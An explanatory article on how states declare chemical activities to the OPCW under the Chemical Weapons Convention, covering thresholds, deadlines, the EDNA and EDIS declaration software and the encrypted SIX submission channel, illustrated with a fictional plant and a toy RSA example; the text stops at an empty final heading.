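# Electronic declarations at the OPCW: the EDNA tool, its successor EDIS and the Secure Information Exchange system

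## What must states declare to the OPCW, and when?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members, called States Parties, to destroy any they hold. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Convention. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), receives and checks governments' reports and sends out inspectors.

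States must file these reports because many of the chemicals that a weapons maker would want also have peaceful uses. Article VI of the Convention lets states make and trade such chemicals for industry, medicine and research, but each state must submit yearly Article VI declarations telling the OPCW what it has done with them. (Weapons stockpiles are declared separately under Article III.) The last declared stockpile, in the United States, was gone by July 2023, and most OPCW inspections now take place at industrial facilities, including 200 of the 229 in 2024, according to the OPCW's annual report for that year (OPCW, 2025).

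Governments have been able to prepare their declarations with OPCW software since November 2008. The first version was the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities (EDNA), and the Electronic Declaration Information System (EDIS) replaced it in February 2020. Since July 2014 governments have also been able to send declarations through an encrypted channel, the Secure Information Exchange system (SIX).

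### From the plant to The Hague

Governments make declarations to the OPCW on behalf of companies, through a National Authority, the office that collects figures from companies and deals with the OPCW. In Britain, for example, the UK government (2025) lists the quantities above which firms must file an electronic declaration with it, and provides a separate form for firms that expect to exceed those quantities in the coming year.

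Under the US rules, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, facilities above the thresholds submit declarations. Smaller facilities and trading companies have to report only their exports and imports. The government does not send their site-level information to the OPCW, but it includes their figures in the national totals.

OPCW members agreed in 2002 on how states should report their totals, but not on how they should collect the data behind them, according to the *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022). They added voluntary guidelines in 2008 because exporting and importing states kept declaring different quantities for the same trade (a transfer discrepancy).

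### Three schedules and a fourth category

The Convention lists the chemicals it monitors in three schedules. The UK government (2016) says the schedules are ranked roughly by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no other use, such as the nerve agent sarin. India's National Authority, NACWC, summarises Schedule 2 for companies as precursors (the ingredients of weapons) and Schedule 3 as dual-use chemicals. Schedule 3 includes triethanolamine, a common ingredient of detergents and cosmetics.

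Plants that make no scheduled chemicals can still be declarable. An "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) makes unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", which include nearly every carbon compound. The UK government says these plants are covered because their equipment is versatile, so a plant that makes a harmless organic chemical this year might be able to make something else next year. The treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, which excludes much of the oil industry.

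For most categories, the treaty sets a quantity above which the state must declare a site and a higher one above which the OPCW may routinely inspect it.

| Category | The state must declare a site above | Routine inspection is possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | No general minimum; laboratories making under 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt | Same facilities |
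| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne of a chemical (depending on which) that a plant produced, processed or consumed | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes of a chemical that a plant produced | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF | 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals across the site, or 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine at one plant | 200 tonnes in either case |

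Suppose a plant called Harbour Works makes a pharmaceutical ingredient from a precursor in part B of Schedule 2. The treaty counts this as consumption because the plant converts the precursor into another chemical. In 2025 the plant uses 4 tonnes of a 60% solution. Only the weight of the precursor counts, so the plant has consumed 2.40 tonnes, to the three figures that the OPCW's rounding rule requires. The state must declare the site because the amount is over 1 tonne, but the site is not open to routine inspection because the amount is under 10 tonnes. If the solution had been 30% or weaker, the state would have had nothing to declare.

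The Schedule 2 declaration rule, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, covers any plant that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to in the next one. Harbour Works therefore stays in its state's declarations for 2026 and 2027 even if it never uses the precursor again. The OPCW's handbook lists missing declarations for sites that have dropped below the threshold as a common problem, and a company that has stopped using a chemical could easily forget to report on it.

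The entry for Harbour Works must include the owner and address, the building that houses the plant, the plant's main activities, its production capacity for the chemical, the quantity it consumed and the type of product it made. Under the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, Schedule 3 sites give a range, such as "200 to 1,000 tonnes", instead of an exact quantity. OCPFs declare even less, broadly their name and location, their main activities, the number of relevant plants and a production range.

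Alongside the site entries, each state reports aggregate national data. These are its yearly totals for each Schedule 2 chemical (production, processing, consumption, imports, exports) and each Schedule 3 chemical (production, imports, exports), with trade broken down by partner country. The totals do not list individual companies or shipments. The 2.40 tonnes from Harbour Works count toward national consumption, and also toward imports if the solution came from abroad.

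A country can owe a declaration without having a declarable plant. Mauritius, Panama and Sri Lanka declared only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals for 2024, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Presumably they import these chemicals. Other states file a nil declaration, which records that they had nothing to declare that year. Without it, the Secretariat could not tell whether a state had no chemical activity or had not done the work of declaring.

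### The calendar

Three deadlines recur every year. For activity during 2026 they fall as follows:

- 2 October 2025 (90 days before the year begins): projected activities and production at Schedule 1 facilities.
- 1 November 2025 (60 days before): the annual declaration on anticipated activities, or ADAA, for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites.
- 31 March 2027 (90 days after the year ends): the annual declaration on past activities, or ADPA. It covers all the categories, including the national totals and an update to the list of OCPFs.

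States thus file declarations for one year of chemical activity over 18 months, and the cycles overlap. OCPFs appear only in the ADPA because the treaty requires no forecast for them.

Far more states file the ADPA than any other declaration. By 31 March 2026, 101 States Parties had submitted theirs for 2024, including 11 nil declarations. For 2026, 41 states had submitted ADAAs and 24 had sent Schedule 1 projections. States have a mixed record of filing on time.

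Some declarations are triggered by events rather than fixed dates. Harbour Works is most likely to encounter the one for additional planned activity. Suppose it had no plans for the precursor when its state filed the ADAA in the autumn of 2024, then won a large order in May 2025. The state must declare the new activity at least five days before it begins, which leaves little time for the company to tell its government and for the government to tell the OPCW. The same five-day rule applies to Schedule 3 sites.

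Schedule 1 chemicals come with longer notice periods, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets out:

- At least 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, both the sending and the receiving state must notify the Secretariat. The exception is saxitoxin, a toxin with uses in medical diagnosis: for 5 milligrams or less, notice by the time of the transfer is enough.
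- A state must declare a new Schedule 1 production facility at least 180 days before operations begin, and must give the same notice of planned changes to an existing one.

Governments have to require earlier notice from companies to meet these deadlines. US firms must notify the Commerce Department at least 45 days before they export or import a Schedule 1 chemical, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. That leaves officials about two weeks to pass the notice on. The ADPAs for 2023 recorded only 29 such transfers worldwide, from 17 declaring states.

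A state that joins the Convention has 30 days to make its initial declarations, after which it enters the yearly cycle.

### How much there is to declare

At the end of 2024 the OPCW counted 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 States Parties. Of these, 5,072 were open to inspection.

| Category | Declarable facilities | Open to inspection | States with declarable facilities | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
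| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 37 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 35 | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 80 | 137 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 80 | 200 |

OCPFs make up 84% of the facilities, and states have to report least about them. For a typical OCPF, the yearly entry on its state's list is nearly all that its government tells the OPCW about it. Inspectors visited 3% of the inspectable OCPFs that year, compared with 18% of the inspectable Schedule 2 sites and 39% of the Schedule 1 facilities. Half of the declared Schedule 2 sites, like Harbour Works, fall between the two Schedule 2 thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten.

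### Why declarations travel as classified papers

A competitor would want to know the capacity of Harbour Works and how much precursor it used last year. Governments may also have security reasons for keeping such information confidential. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017), states accept intrusive verification, and in return the organisation asks only for information it needs and protects what it receives.

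Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the Convention. It then receives one of three classifications, in rising order of sensitivity: OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected or OPCW Highly Protected (OPCW, 2008). The choice depends on how much disclosure could harm a state, a firm or the Convention, and how much advantage it could give to others. One of the eight states that once declared chemical weapons has asked the OPCW to treat even its name as highly protected, so the annual report refers to it as "a State Party".

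A state may not use classification to conceal a breach of the Convention, and any State Party can ask the Secretariat for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, including their owners, addresses and chemicals.

States must deliver confidential material to the OPCW in The Hague either by hand, through an official representative, or electronically, through the Secure Information Exchange (SIX) system. They can use ordinary post and email only for unclassified documents. Before SIX came into use in July 2014, a government that marked its declaration confidential had to have it delivered by hand.

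### Preparing, sending and storing

EDIS and SIX are separate systems with different functions, although the OPCW's annual report covers them under a single heading. EDIS, like EDNA before it, is software that a National Authority uses to enter declaration data and generate a declaration file. SIX is only a channel for sending classified documents securely. The Verification Information System (VIS) is the Secretariat's own set of databases and applications, which stores data from declarations and inspections.

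A state can use EDIS and SIX independently. The National Authority responsible for Harbour Works could prepare its declaration in EDIS, copy the file to a USB stick and have a diplomat hand it over. It could also complete the forms without EDIS and send them through SIX, since the OPCW describes SIX as a channel for classified documents in general. "Electronic declaration" can therefore mean either a file that software produced or one that arrived over a network, and counts of the two will not match.

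States can still submit declarations on paper. The OPCW asks for black ink on white sheets that an ordinary flat-bed scanner can read, and does not allow red paper.

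## How do EDNA and its successor EDIS turn plant records into a declaration?

In the Convention's early years, governments sent their declarations to the Secretariat on paper. The Secretariat also gives member states declaration data about one another, and this too was on paper. Someone had to type or scan the figures before a computer could search them or add them up, which could introduce mistakes.

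Officials in the National Authority enter the data themselves, formerly in EDNA and now in EDIS. The program checks their entries, adds up the national totals and writes a file that the Secretariat can load into its database. The OPCW took eight years to get from the first detailed plan for such a tool to a first version.

### A common file format

In September 2000, 35 data specialists and future users from 19 states met in The Hague to plan the move to electronic declarations. According to the OPCW's *Results of the Technical Workshop on the Development of Electronic Tools* (2000), some states were already sending their data electronically as well as on paper. The participants expected that exchanging diskettes or CD-ROMs would save work for both the states and the OPCW and reduce processing errors. They also thought declarations would become clearer because everyone would use the same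 names for the same things.

For that they needed an agreed file format. The Secretariat had drafted one, the Common Transmission File Structure (CTFS), and had revised it after comments from states. The format specifies where each item of a declaration goes in the file and how to write it, so the Secretariat needs only one program to read files from any national database that can write CTFS files.

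Participants then had to decide what software the OPCW should offer. Many states had already built their own declaration databases, and the workshop concluded that the OPCW's tool should not replace them. The tool would let an official fill in forms on a screen and get a CTFS file, or open a CTFS file and get the completed forms. It would also look for gaps and contradictions and support the OPCW's six official languages. Each file would carry a checksum, a number calculated from the contents that no longer matches if they change in transit. The software would be free for states and had to run on Windows 98.

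A state with its own database could keep it and convert the output, while a state without one could use the OPCW's tool. Britain, for example, had a national declaration database, through which companies submitted their figures for 2010, according to the UK government's *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals*.

The workshop's project plan called for states to receive the tool during 2001, but the OPCW released EDNA only in November 2008. One likely reason is that the plan was for the tool to write files for VIS, the Secretariat's database, which did not yet exist. The Director-General did not present the concept for VIS to the OPCW's Executive Council until January 2005, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2020).

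### EDNA's versions, and what users wanted from them

The OPCW's *Electronic Declaration Software for National Authorities* (2008) announced two releases. The first would cover OCPFs and aggregate national data, and the second, in the second half of 2009, would add Schedules 1, 2 and 3. This order was sensible because OCPFs have the shortest entries.

Version 1.0 came out as planned. It included a database of chemicals and could both print the standard paper forms and write an electronic file, which removed the need for retyping. According to the OPCW, an authorised representative of the state still had to bring that file to the Secretariat in The Hague on a CD-ROM.

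The software also had its own database, in which officials could keep information they did not intend to submit, although the workshop in 2000 had specifically said that the project should not produce a database for National Authorities. A state without one would want somewhere to keep last year's figures, and by 2010 some users were asking for a tool that could manage their entire data set.

Version 2.0 followed at the end of 2009. It added Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, the ADAAs for those sites, and an option to calculate national totals automatically. Users who upgraded kept their stored data. The Secretariat offered a five-hour course for beginners and a three-hour one for version 1.0 users, both in English only, according to the OPCW's *New Version of the Electronic Declaration Tool for National Authorities* (2009).

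Version 2.0 left out Schedule 1, despite the 2008 plan. This inconvenienced only the couple of dozen states with Schedule 1 facilities, which had to prepare one part of their declaration electronically and another on paper.

The OPCW collected complaints like this one at meetings for users. It held the first in May 2009, six months after the release. Before the second, in July 2010, it sent out a questionnaire, which 33 states answered. Twenty-six people from 18 states attended that meeting, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Second User-Group Forum for the Electronic Declaration Tool* (2010). Thirteen people from 10 states attended the third meeting, in July 2012, although 40 states had answered a survey beforehand.

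Users made four main requests in 2010, and they had to wait between two and ten years for them:

| Request | Raised in | When users got it |
|---|---|---|
| Better reports, previews and warnings | 2010 | September 2012, in EDNA 2.5 |
| A secure way to send declarations electronically | 2010 and 2012 | July 2014, with SIX |
| Schedule 1 declarations | 2010 and 2012 | In a later version of EDNA; the Secretariat showed a prototype in July 2012 |
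| Use by several offices of the same government | 2010 and 2012 | February 2020, in EDIS |

The Secretariat had told the 2010 meeting that a request did not commit it to act, and it placed the last item after the others. In 2012 it told users that it had initially analysed the difficulties and that the work would depend on first finishing version 2.5 and the Schedule 1 module, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Third User-Group Forum for the Electronic Declaration Tool* (2012).

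EDNA had two more releases in this period. Version 2.1 appeared in June 2010, just before the second meeting. The Secretariat gave participants at the third meeting a preliminary copy of version 2.5, asked for comments by early August and released it on 20 September 2012, about six weeks before the ADAAs for 2013 were due. The latest version named in the OPCW's *Electronic Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2020) is 3.3.1, from January 2018. By then the Schedule 1 gap had closed, and ten states used EDNA to declare their Schedule 1 facilities for 2019.

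### Filling in a declaration

The OPCW's *EDNA User Guide* for version 2.5 describes EDNA as a Windows program designed for a stand-alone computer. EDNA can store its data on that computer or on a central server. The OPCW prefers local storage for most offices because EDNA can then make its own backups, whereas a server needs IT staff to do that.

An official starts by opening a new declaration. By default, it is an ADPA for the year after the latest one in the database, but the official can change the type and year. The official also picks a default confidentiality classification and decides whether EDNA should calculate the national totals. That last choice is best made at the start, because changing it later can erase totals that someone has already entered.

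EDNA keeps a permanent list of plant sites, which starts empty. The official adds each site once, with a code, name, owner and address. The list can also include sites below the declaration threshold, as well as traders and customs offices, which never appear in a declaration as sites but supply figures for the national totals. The official can add private fields for details such as a contact person's telephone number, and EDNA leaves these out of the file for the OPCW.

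A state that has declared on paper for years does not have to type in the data for its whole industry. According to a 2012 OPCW flyer, the Secretariat would, on written request, supply a CD with a recent declaration in electronic form, which the official could import to fill the list.

The official ticks the sites that belong in this year's declaration and can filter the list to show only sites from a previous declaration. Harbour Works, the Schedule 2 plant from the earlier example, would therefore still appear after it had stopped using its precursor, but the official has to know that it still belongs in the declaration.

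EDNA can also copy a site's entry from the previous year into the new declaration. The copy replaces anything already there, so the official should copy first and edit afterwards. Copying saves a lot of typing when little has changed at the site, but it also makes it easy to declare last year's activity again by mistake. The OPCW reminds users that copied entries often need updating.

EDNA comes loaded with the chemicals from the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals*. Officials search for them by name or by CAS number, a unique number that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each substance. For a Schedule 2 site, EDNA offers only the chemicals relevant to Schedule 2. Officials cannot change a chemical's official details, except the customs code, but they can enter a preferred name, which EDNA prints in the declaration instead of the Convention's name.

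Users can also add a chemical that is missing from the list. They will probably need to, because NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* keeps growing. Its 2024 edition covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023, including 84 newly added to Schedule 1.

The official then enters how much of each chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, along with details of the individual plants. Every amount needs a unit. The user guide includes this reminder more than once, presumably because people had been getting it wrong. Entering Harbour Works' 2.40 tonnes as 2.40 kilograms would make the declared amount a thousand times too small.

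EDNA distinguishes errors from warnings. An error, such as text in a number field or a negative quantity, stops the official from continuing until they correct it. A warning marks something that looks inconsistent or incomplete, such as a national import total that does not match the sum of the imports from each country. Clicking on the warning takes the official to the relevant field.

The OPCW took these checks from the rules that its VIS applies to incoming declarations, so a National Authority can find many of the problems that the Secretariat would otherwise raise weeks later. The official can still submit a declaration with outstanding warnings after ticking a box to confirm having reviewed them. This is reasonable, since unusual figures are sometimes correct. The checks also cannot detect a figure that is plausible but wrong, and the OPCW cautions users that a declaration without warnings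 may still contain mistakes.

The official can set a confidentiality level for the whole declaration, for one form or for a single field, and the most specific setting applies. The state could mark the production capacity of Harbour Works as OPCW Highly Protected while leaving its address unclassified. Before submission, EDNA shows the highest level used in the declaration and prompts the official to confirm it. The OPCW recommends that the state tell the Secretariat this level when it hands over the file.

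### Two plants and one import

A computer helps most with the declaration's totals. In EDNA's manual mode, the official adds up the figures elsewhere and types in one total per chemical. In automatic mode, EDNA adds up the figures for each facility.

The state's ADPA for 2025, for example, covers the precursor that Harbour Works uses, which has a declaration threshold of 1 tonne. Harbour Works consumed 2.40 tonnes of it. A second plant, Mill Road, made 6.50 tonnes, converted 5.90 tonnes into a flame retardant and sold the other 0.60 tonnes to Harbour Works. The rest of Harbour Works' supply came from a trading company that imported 3 tonnes of a 60% solution from Belgium. That solution contained 1.80 tonnes of the precursor.

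Both plants exceeded 1 tonne, so the official enters them as Schedule 2 sites. EDNA carries their figures over to the national totals and locks them there. The official cannot change the 2.40 tonnes in the totals without changing it in the entry for the site. The trading company has no plant, so the official adds it to the totals as an import/export entity and types in its 1.80 tonnes, with Belgium as the country of origin. EDNA adds up the columns:

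| | Produced (tonnes) | Consumed (tonnes) | Imported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Works | 0 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Mill Road | 6.50 | 5.90 | 0 |
| Trading company | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| National total | 6.50 | 8.30 | 1.80 |

The declaration sent to The Hague has an entry for each of the two plants, the figures from the bottom row of this table, and a line attributing the 1.80 tonnes of imports to Belgium. It does not name the trading company. The sale from Mill Road to Harbour Works is also left out, because the totals include only cross-border trade.

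In this example, production plus imports equals consumption (6.50 + 1.80 = 8.30). Real figures would rarely match exactly, because companies keep stocks from one year to the next.

If the official had entered Harbour Works' consumption in kilograms, EDNA would have calculated a national total of 5.90 tonnes instead of 8.30. The total would still have agreed with the site entries, because both would have contained the same mistake. Automatic mode therefore prevents errors in adding and copying, but it passes on errors in the data. It also requires the state to have figures for every importer. A state that gets its trade figures from customs as a single number per chemical might find manual mode easier, although it could also enter the customs office as one import/export entity.

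A state may report any country's share below the threshold as "less than 1 tonne", and version 2.5 of EDNA added an option to do this. Suppose the trading company had bought 1.50 tonnes of the precursor from Belgium and 0.30 tonnes from France. If the official ticks a box, EDNA replaces the French figure with "less than 1 tonne" but leaves the national total at 1.80 tonnes. Anyone who sees the declaration can still work out the French figure by subtraction, so the option hides exact amounts only when there are at least two small entries.

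### Export and corrections

When the declaration is ready, the official opens the submission window, confirms the classification and the warnings, and promises to deliver the package unaltered. EDNA then writes the declaration as an XML file. XML is a general-purpose text format that labels each piece of data. It replaced CTFS as the main format, and EDNA can convert files between the two.

It can also check files produced by other software. This follows the principle of the 2000 workshop that a state with its own database can keep using it if the output follows the common format. The OPCW counts a declaration as electronic only if it includes XML files, so a scanned form on a CD does not qualify.

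EDNA could burn the package straight to a CD, which a diplomat then delivered with a covering letter. Many states now send the file through the encrypted SIX channel instead. According to the OPCW (2026), the Secretariat had received 72 ADPAs for 2025 by 21 April 2026, 42 of them through SIX.

Submitting a declaration stamps it with the date and time, and EDNA marks all later changes as amendments. Suppose Mill Road discovers in April that it consumed 5.70 tonnes, not 5.90. The official corrects the entry, EDNA labels that form as updated, and the state sends the whole declaration again. Version 2.1 let states send only the amendments, but the OPCW removed this option in version 2.5 because it occasionally led to submission mistakes.

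An official who stamps a declaration by accident can remove the stamp if the file has not left the office. The OPCW warns, in capital letters, against removing it after that, because the state's database and the Secretariat's would then record different versions as the original and could end up with different data for the same year.

The state must also preserve its own records, because the XML file contains the totals but not the breakdown behind them. A National Authority that loses its EDNA database cannot recover the trading company's figures from the declaration it sent to The Hague. When EDNA runs on a single computer, it periodically prompts users to make a backup.

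### EDIS

The Secretariat began work on EDIS, the successor to EDNA, in 2018. It planned to release EDIS in 2019, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2019). It gave EDNA users a trial version in the last quarter of that year and officially released EDIS in February 2020. By then it had already stopped offering courses on EDNA.

EDIS is a web application. Its first release could do everything EDNA did, and officials still select sites, enter quantities and produce a file. The biggest change was that several people in different places could work on one declaration, which users had been requesting since 2010.

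EDNA handled merging files from different agencies badly. Suppose a state's economics ministry collected data from plants and its customs service collected data on trade. Each could install EDNA and produce a file, and EDNA could merge the two. But in automatic mode it would not import a file that contained national totals. In manual mode it would, but if both files had an entry for the same precursor, EDNA kept both without alerting anyone, so officials had to find the duplicates themselves.

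EDIS has a module for managing users, which lets a state divide up the work. Companies can use EDIS too. The person responsible for declarations at Harbour Works could enter the 2.40 tonnes, and the National Authority would receive the figure electronically. In a state without a national system like Britain's, that removes one more round of copying, and the person entering the figure can check it against the plant's own records.

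The release also added forms for a declaration unrelated to industry, in which states must tell the OPCW which riot control agents (mainly tear gases) they hold. It added user management for SIX too, presumably for the accounts of officials who may send and receive documents through that channel. In January 2020 the OPCW expected to add user management in a later release that year, but its *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2021) lists it as part of the first release.

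EDIS has to be updated when the Convention's lists of chemicals change. In 2019 the members amended the lists for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Nobody could declare the new chemicals with EDIS until the software included them. The OPCW's *Electronic Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities* (2021) describes the update that added them, version 1.1.1. The update came in September 2020, only weeks before the deadline for declaring Schedule 1 activities projected for 2021.

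Version 2 followed in September 2021 and added declarations and reports on old chemical weapons, munitions from before 1946 that still turn up in places like First World War battlefields. A smaller update in December, version 2.1, adapted EDIS to new declaration forms that the OPCW published on 1 January 2022, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Verification Information System* (2022).

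The two additions concern very different numbers of states. By the end of 2024, 190 states had told the OPCW whether they possessed riot control agents, but only 19 had ever declared old chemical weapons, so version 2's main new feature was of no use to most members.

The Secretariat had tentatively planned another release for 2024, but it did not happen. The OPCW cited its own priorities and too little demand from States Parties for new features. Its report for that year does not give a new date.

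The first reason is plausible because the Secretariat was also rebuilding the part of VIS that stores industry declarations, a project that was only 40% complete at the end of 2024. It had also paused work on new data-analysis software, again because of its priorities.

Too little demand for improvements to EDIS could mean that its users were content with it, since it had delivered the last of the four main requests from 2010. It could also mean that many states were not using EDIS and so had little reason to ask for improvements. In 2022, two years after the OPCW had replaced EDNA, 24 states prepared their ADPAs with EDNA and 24 with EDIS.

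## How does the Secure Information Exchange system deliver a classified declaration?

EDIS produces a declaration file on the National Authority's own computer, and the state must then send it to The Hague. If the state has classified any information in the file, such as the production capacity of Harbour Works, it must send the file with a diplomat or through the Secure Information Exchange system (SIX).

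### The diplomatic pouch

Before SIX, the National Authority usually sent a classified declaration by diplomatic pouch, a sealed bag for official papers that other countries may not open. The pouch went to the state's permanent representation, its diplomatic office for dealing with the OPCW, and an authorised representative delivered the declaration to the Secretariat by hand.

A CD-ROM from EDNA travelled no faster than paper. If the pouch took a week and the diplomat another day or two, the National Authority would have had to finish a declaration due on 31 March by about 22 March. Correcting a mistake found on 25 March would have meant sending another pouch.

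When the Secretariat announced the new system in the OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014), it linked this route to late declarations. It asks states that miss a deadline to fill in a questionnaire, and "logistical difficulties" with sending the declaration were among the reasons they cited most often. This is weak evidence because the phrase appears to be the questionnaire's own wording, so a state that had simply finished late could easily have chosen it. The Secretariat also did not say how many states cited it or how many days they had lost.

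Some officials occasionally bypassed the official route and sent the Secretariat confidential information by post or in plain email, so other people might have read it on the way.

The Secretariat sent its confidential letters through the same diplomatic offices in the opposite direction. If it had a question about a declaration, the question and the answer had to be delivered separately.

### From project to portal

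The Secretariat began the SIX project in 2012. It wanted a channel that added little cost and used existing equipment and procedures. In 2013 it completed a feasibility study, demonstrated the process to delegates from member states and ran a pilot, in which several states set up the software, exchanged encryption keys with the Secretariat and sent test documents.

In January 2014 the OPCW still expected to open SIX in time for the ADPAs for 2013, due at the end of March. SIX opened in July, so the ADPAs for 2014 were the first full round that could use it. Even so, SIX took only about two years from start to launch, while EDNA, a harder project, took eight.

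Auditors examined the system's security before the launch, and 16 states had registered by March 2015, according to the *Report by Mr Aladdin Alhmedawi Facilitator of the Secure Information Exchange System* (2015). Spain, Canada and the United Kingdom told other members how they had set it up. Twelve officials from 11 states attended a training session in December 2014. An English-only online course followed in 2015, and French and Spanish versions were available by September 2017.

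Users at first logged in through a WebVPN, a separate login layer in front of the SIX portal. Between late 2017 and mid-2018, the Secretariat removed this layer, put the portal behind a firewall that blocks malicious web traffic, and added a second login factor, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2018).

In May 2020 the Secretariat replaced the portal with a new one, which the OPCW connected to a single login page for all its online resources for states. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had made it harder to hand over documents in person. States used SIX more that year, and the Secretariat thought the pandemic might be the reason.

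### Keys, signatures and fingerprints

Two offices could exchange secret files using a shared password, but one would first have to deliver the password to the other securely. With a few dozen governments, that would take a few dozen deliveries by pouch.

The Secure Information Exchange (SIX) system uses public-key encryption. Each user has a pair of keys, which are very long numbers that a program generates together. Users give their public key to the people they correspond with and keep their private key secret. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a file, making it unreadable without the matching private key.

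RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, shows how a message encrypted with a public key can be decrypted with a private one. Suppose the Secretariat publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps 7 secret. To encrypt the number 4, an official cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The Secretariat raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and takes the remainder, which is 4. The OPCW sets the technical requirements for SIX keys in its user guidelines.

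An eavesdropper who knows 3, 33 and 31 still needs the 7. They could find it here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with today's computers when the number has 600 digits.

A digital signature uses the keys the other way round. To sign the number 4, the Secretariat raises it to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 16. Anyone can then use the public numbers to check that the signer knew the 7, because 16 cubed is 4,096, which leaves the original 4 when divided by 33.

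The program signs a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches it. The signature shows that the file came from whoever holds the private key and that nobody has altered it. The diplomat's identity and the sealed bag used to establish both.

Encryption protects a message only if the sender has the recipient's real public key. If an intruder intercepted the message in which an official sent the Secretariat a new public key, and replaced that key with their own, the Secretariat would encrypt its letters to the official with the intruder's key, and the intruder could read them.

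The fingerprint protects against this. It is a sequence of characters that a program calculates from the public key, and it is short enough for a person to compare. The state gives the Secretariat the fingerprint of each user's key on its registration form, so the Secretariat can check whether the key it has received produces the same fingerprint.

The check works only if the intruder cannot also change the form. Under the original terms of use, states sent both the form and the key through diplomatic channels. Since May 2025 they have been able to email both. Email is more convenient, but someone who controlled the official's mailbox could replace the key and the fingerprint together. Both sides remain responsible for verifying the keys, and reading out the fingerprint over the phone would be enough.

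### Sending the declaration for Harbour Works

The National Authority has to register before it can send anything. Its head signs a form that names the people who may use SIX and gives their job titles, telephone numbers, email addresses and key fingerprints. Each state could originally name two people. The current terms, in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), allow four, which gives states more cover when someone is away.

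The state chooses one of the four as its main contact, and the Secretariat advises it to register government email addresses instead of free web-based ones. The state must also report immediately when a user leaves or changes jobs, because a former official could otherwise still receive classified documents.

Each user generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The user also downloads the Secretariat's public key from Catalyst, the OPCW's online platform for states, and imports it into the encryption program.

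Suppose the official finishes the ADPA for 2025, with its entries for Harbour Works and Mill Road, on Monday 30 March 2026, one day before the deadline. The covering letter needs a signature, so the official signs it on paper and scans it. The state does not normally have to send the paper original as well.

The official then signs the files with their own private key and encrypts them with the Secretariat's public key before uploading them, so the declaration is already unreadable when it leaves the National Authority. The current terms require both steps for unclassified documents too. The only exception is a message that delivers a user's new public key.

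To log in, the official needs a password and a PIN, which they have to remember, and a software token, which they have to possess. The registration form offers the token by email, on an iPhone or on an Android phone. A thief who had only the password could not get in. The official uploads the encrypted files, and four notifications follow:

1. At 16:05 a message on the official's screen confirms the upload. The official can ask for a copy by email.
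2. An automatic email alerts the Secretariat that files are ready to download.
3. At 09:20 on Tuesday someone at the Secretariat downloads them, and the official gets an automatic email confirming it.
4. At 11:00, after decrypting the files, a member of staff writes to the official to confirm that this worked. The state's Permanent Representative, its ambassador to the OPCW, gets a copy.

The fourth notification is the one to wait for, because the upload and download would have succeeded even if the official had encrypted the declaration with the wrong key. Someone would have discovered the problem only when trying to open the files, and the Secretariat would then have asked the official to send them again.

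Corrections go through SIX in the same way. When Mill Road revises its consumption figure in April, the official has to explain how the new version relates to the old one. An official who sends the wrong file can recall it but must give the Secretariat a reason. If staff have already downloaded the file, the recall presumably works only if they delete it.

### When a declaration counts as received

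Under the OPCW's original terms, a declaration counted as submitted at the time of upload, provided that the Secretariat could later download it. If a technical fault in SIX prevented the download, the state was not in breach of its duty to declare on time.

Under the current terms, a declaration counts as received on the date and time of the "first successful transmission". The OPCW does not define this phrase in the terms, so it could mean the official's upload or the Secretariat's download. The difference matters only when the deadline falls between the two. For example, if a declaration is due on 31 March, and the official uploads it at 23:30 that day but the Secretariat downloads it the next morning, it is on time if "transmission" means the upload and late if it means the download.

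The OPCW probably means the upload, because that was the old rule and the current terms make the Secretariat responsible for protecting a file as soon as the upload succeeds. However, the same phrase now applies to documents that the Secretariat sends to states. If it means the upload there too, a state could officially have received a letter that nobody in its National Authority had downloaded. The original terms counted a document from the Secretariat as received only after the download.

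The OPCW also dropped the written clause that protected states from faults in SIX. The Secretariat would still find it hard to blame a state for a failure of the Secretariat's own server, and its logs would show what had happened.

### Account faults near the deadline

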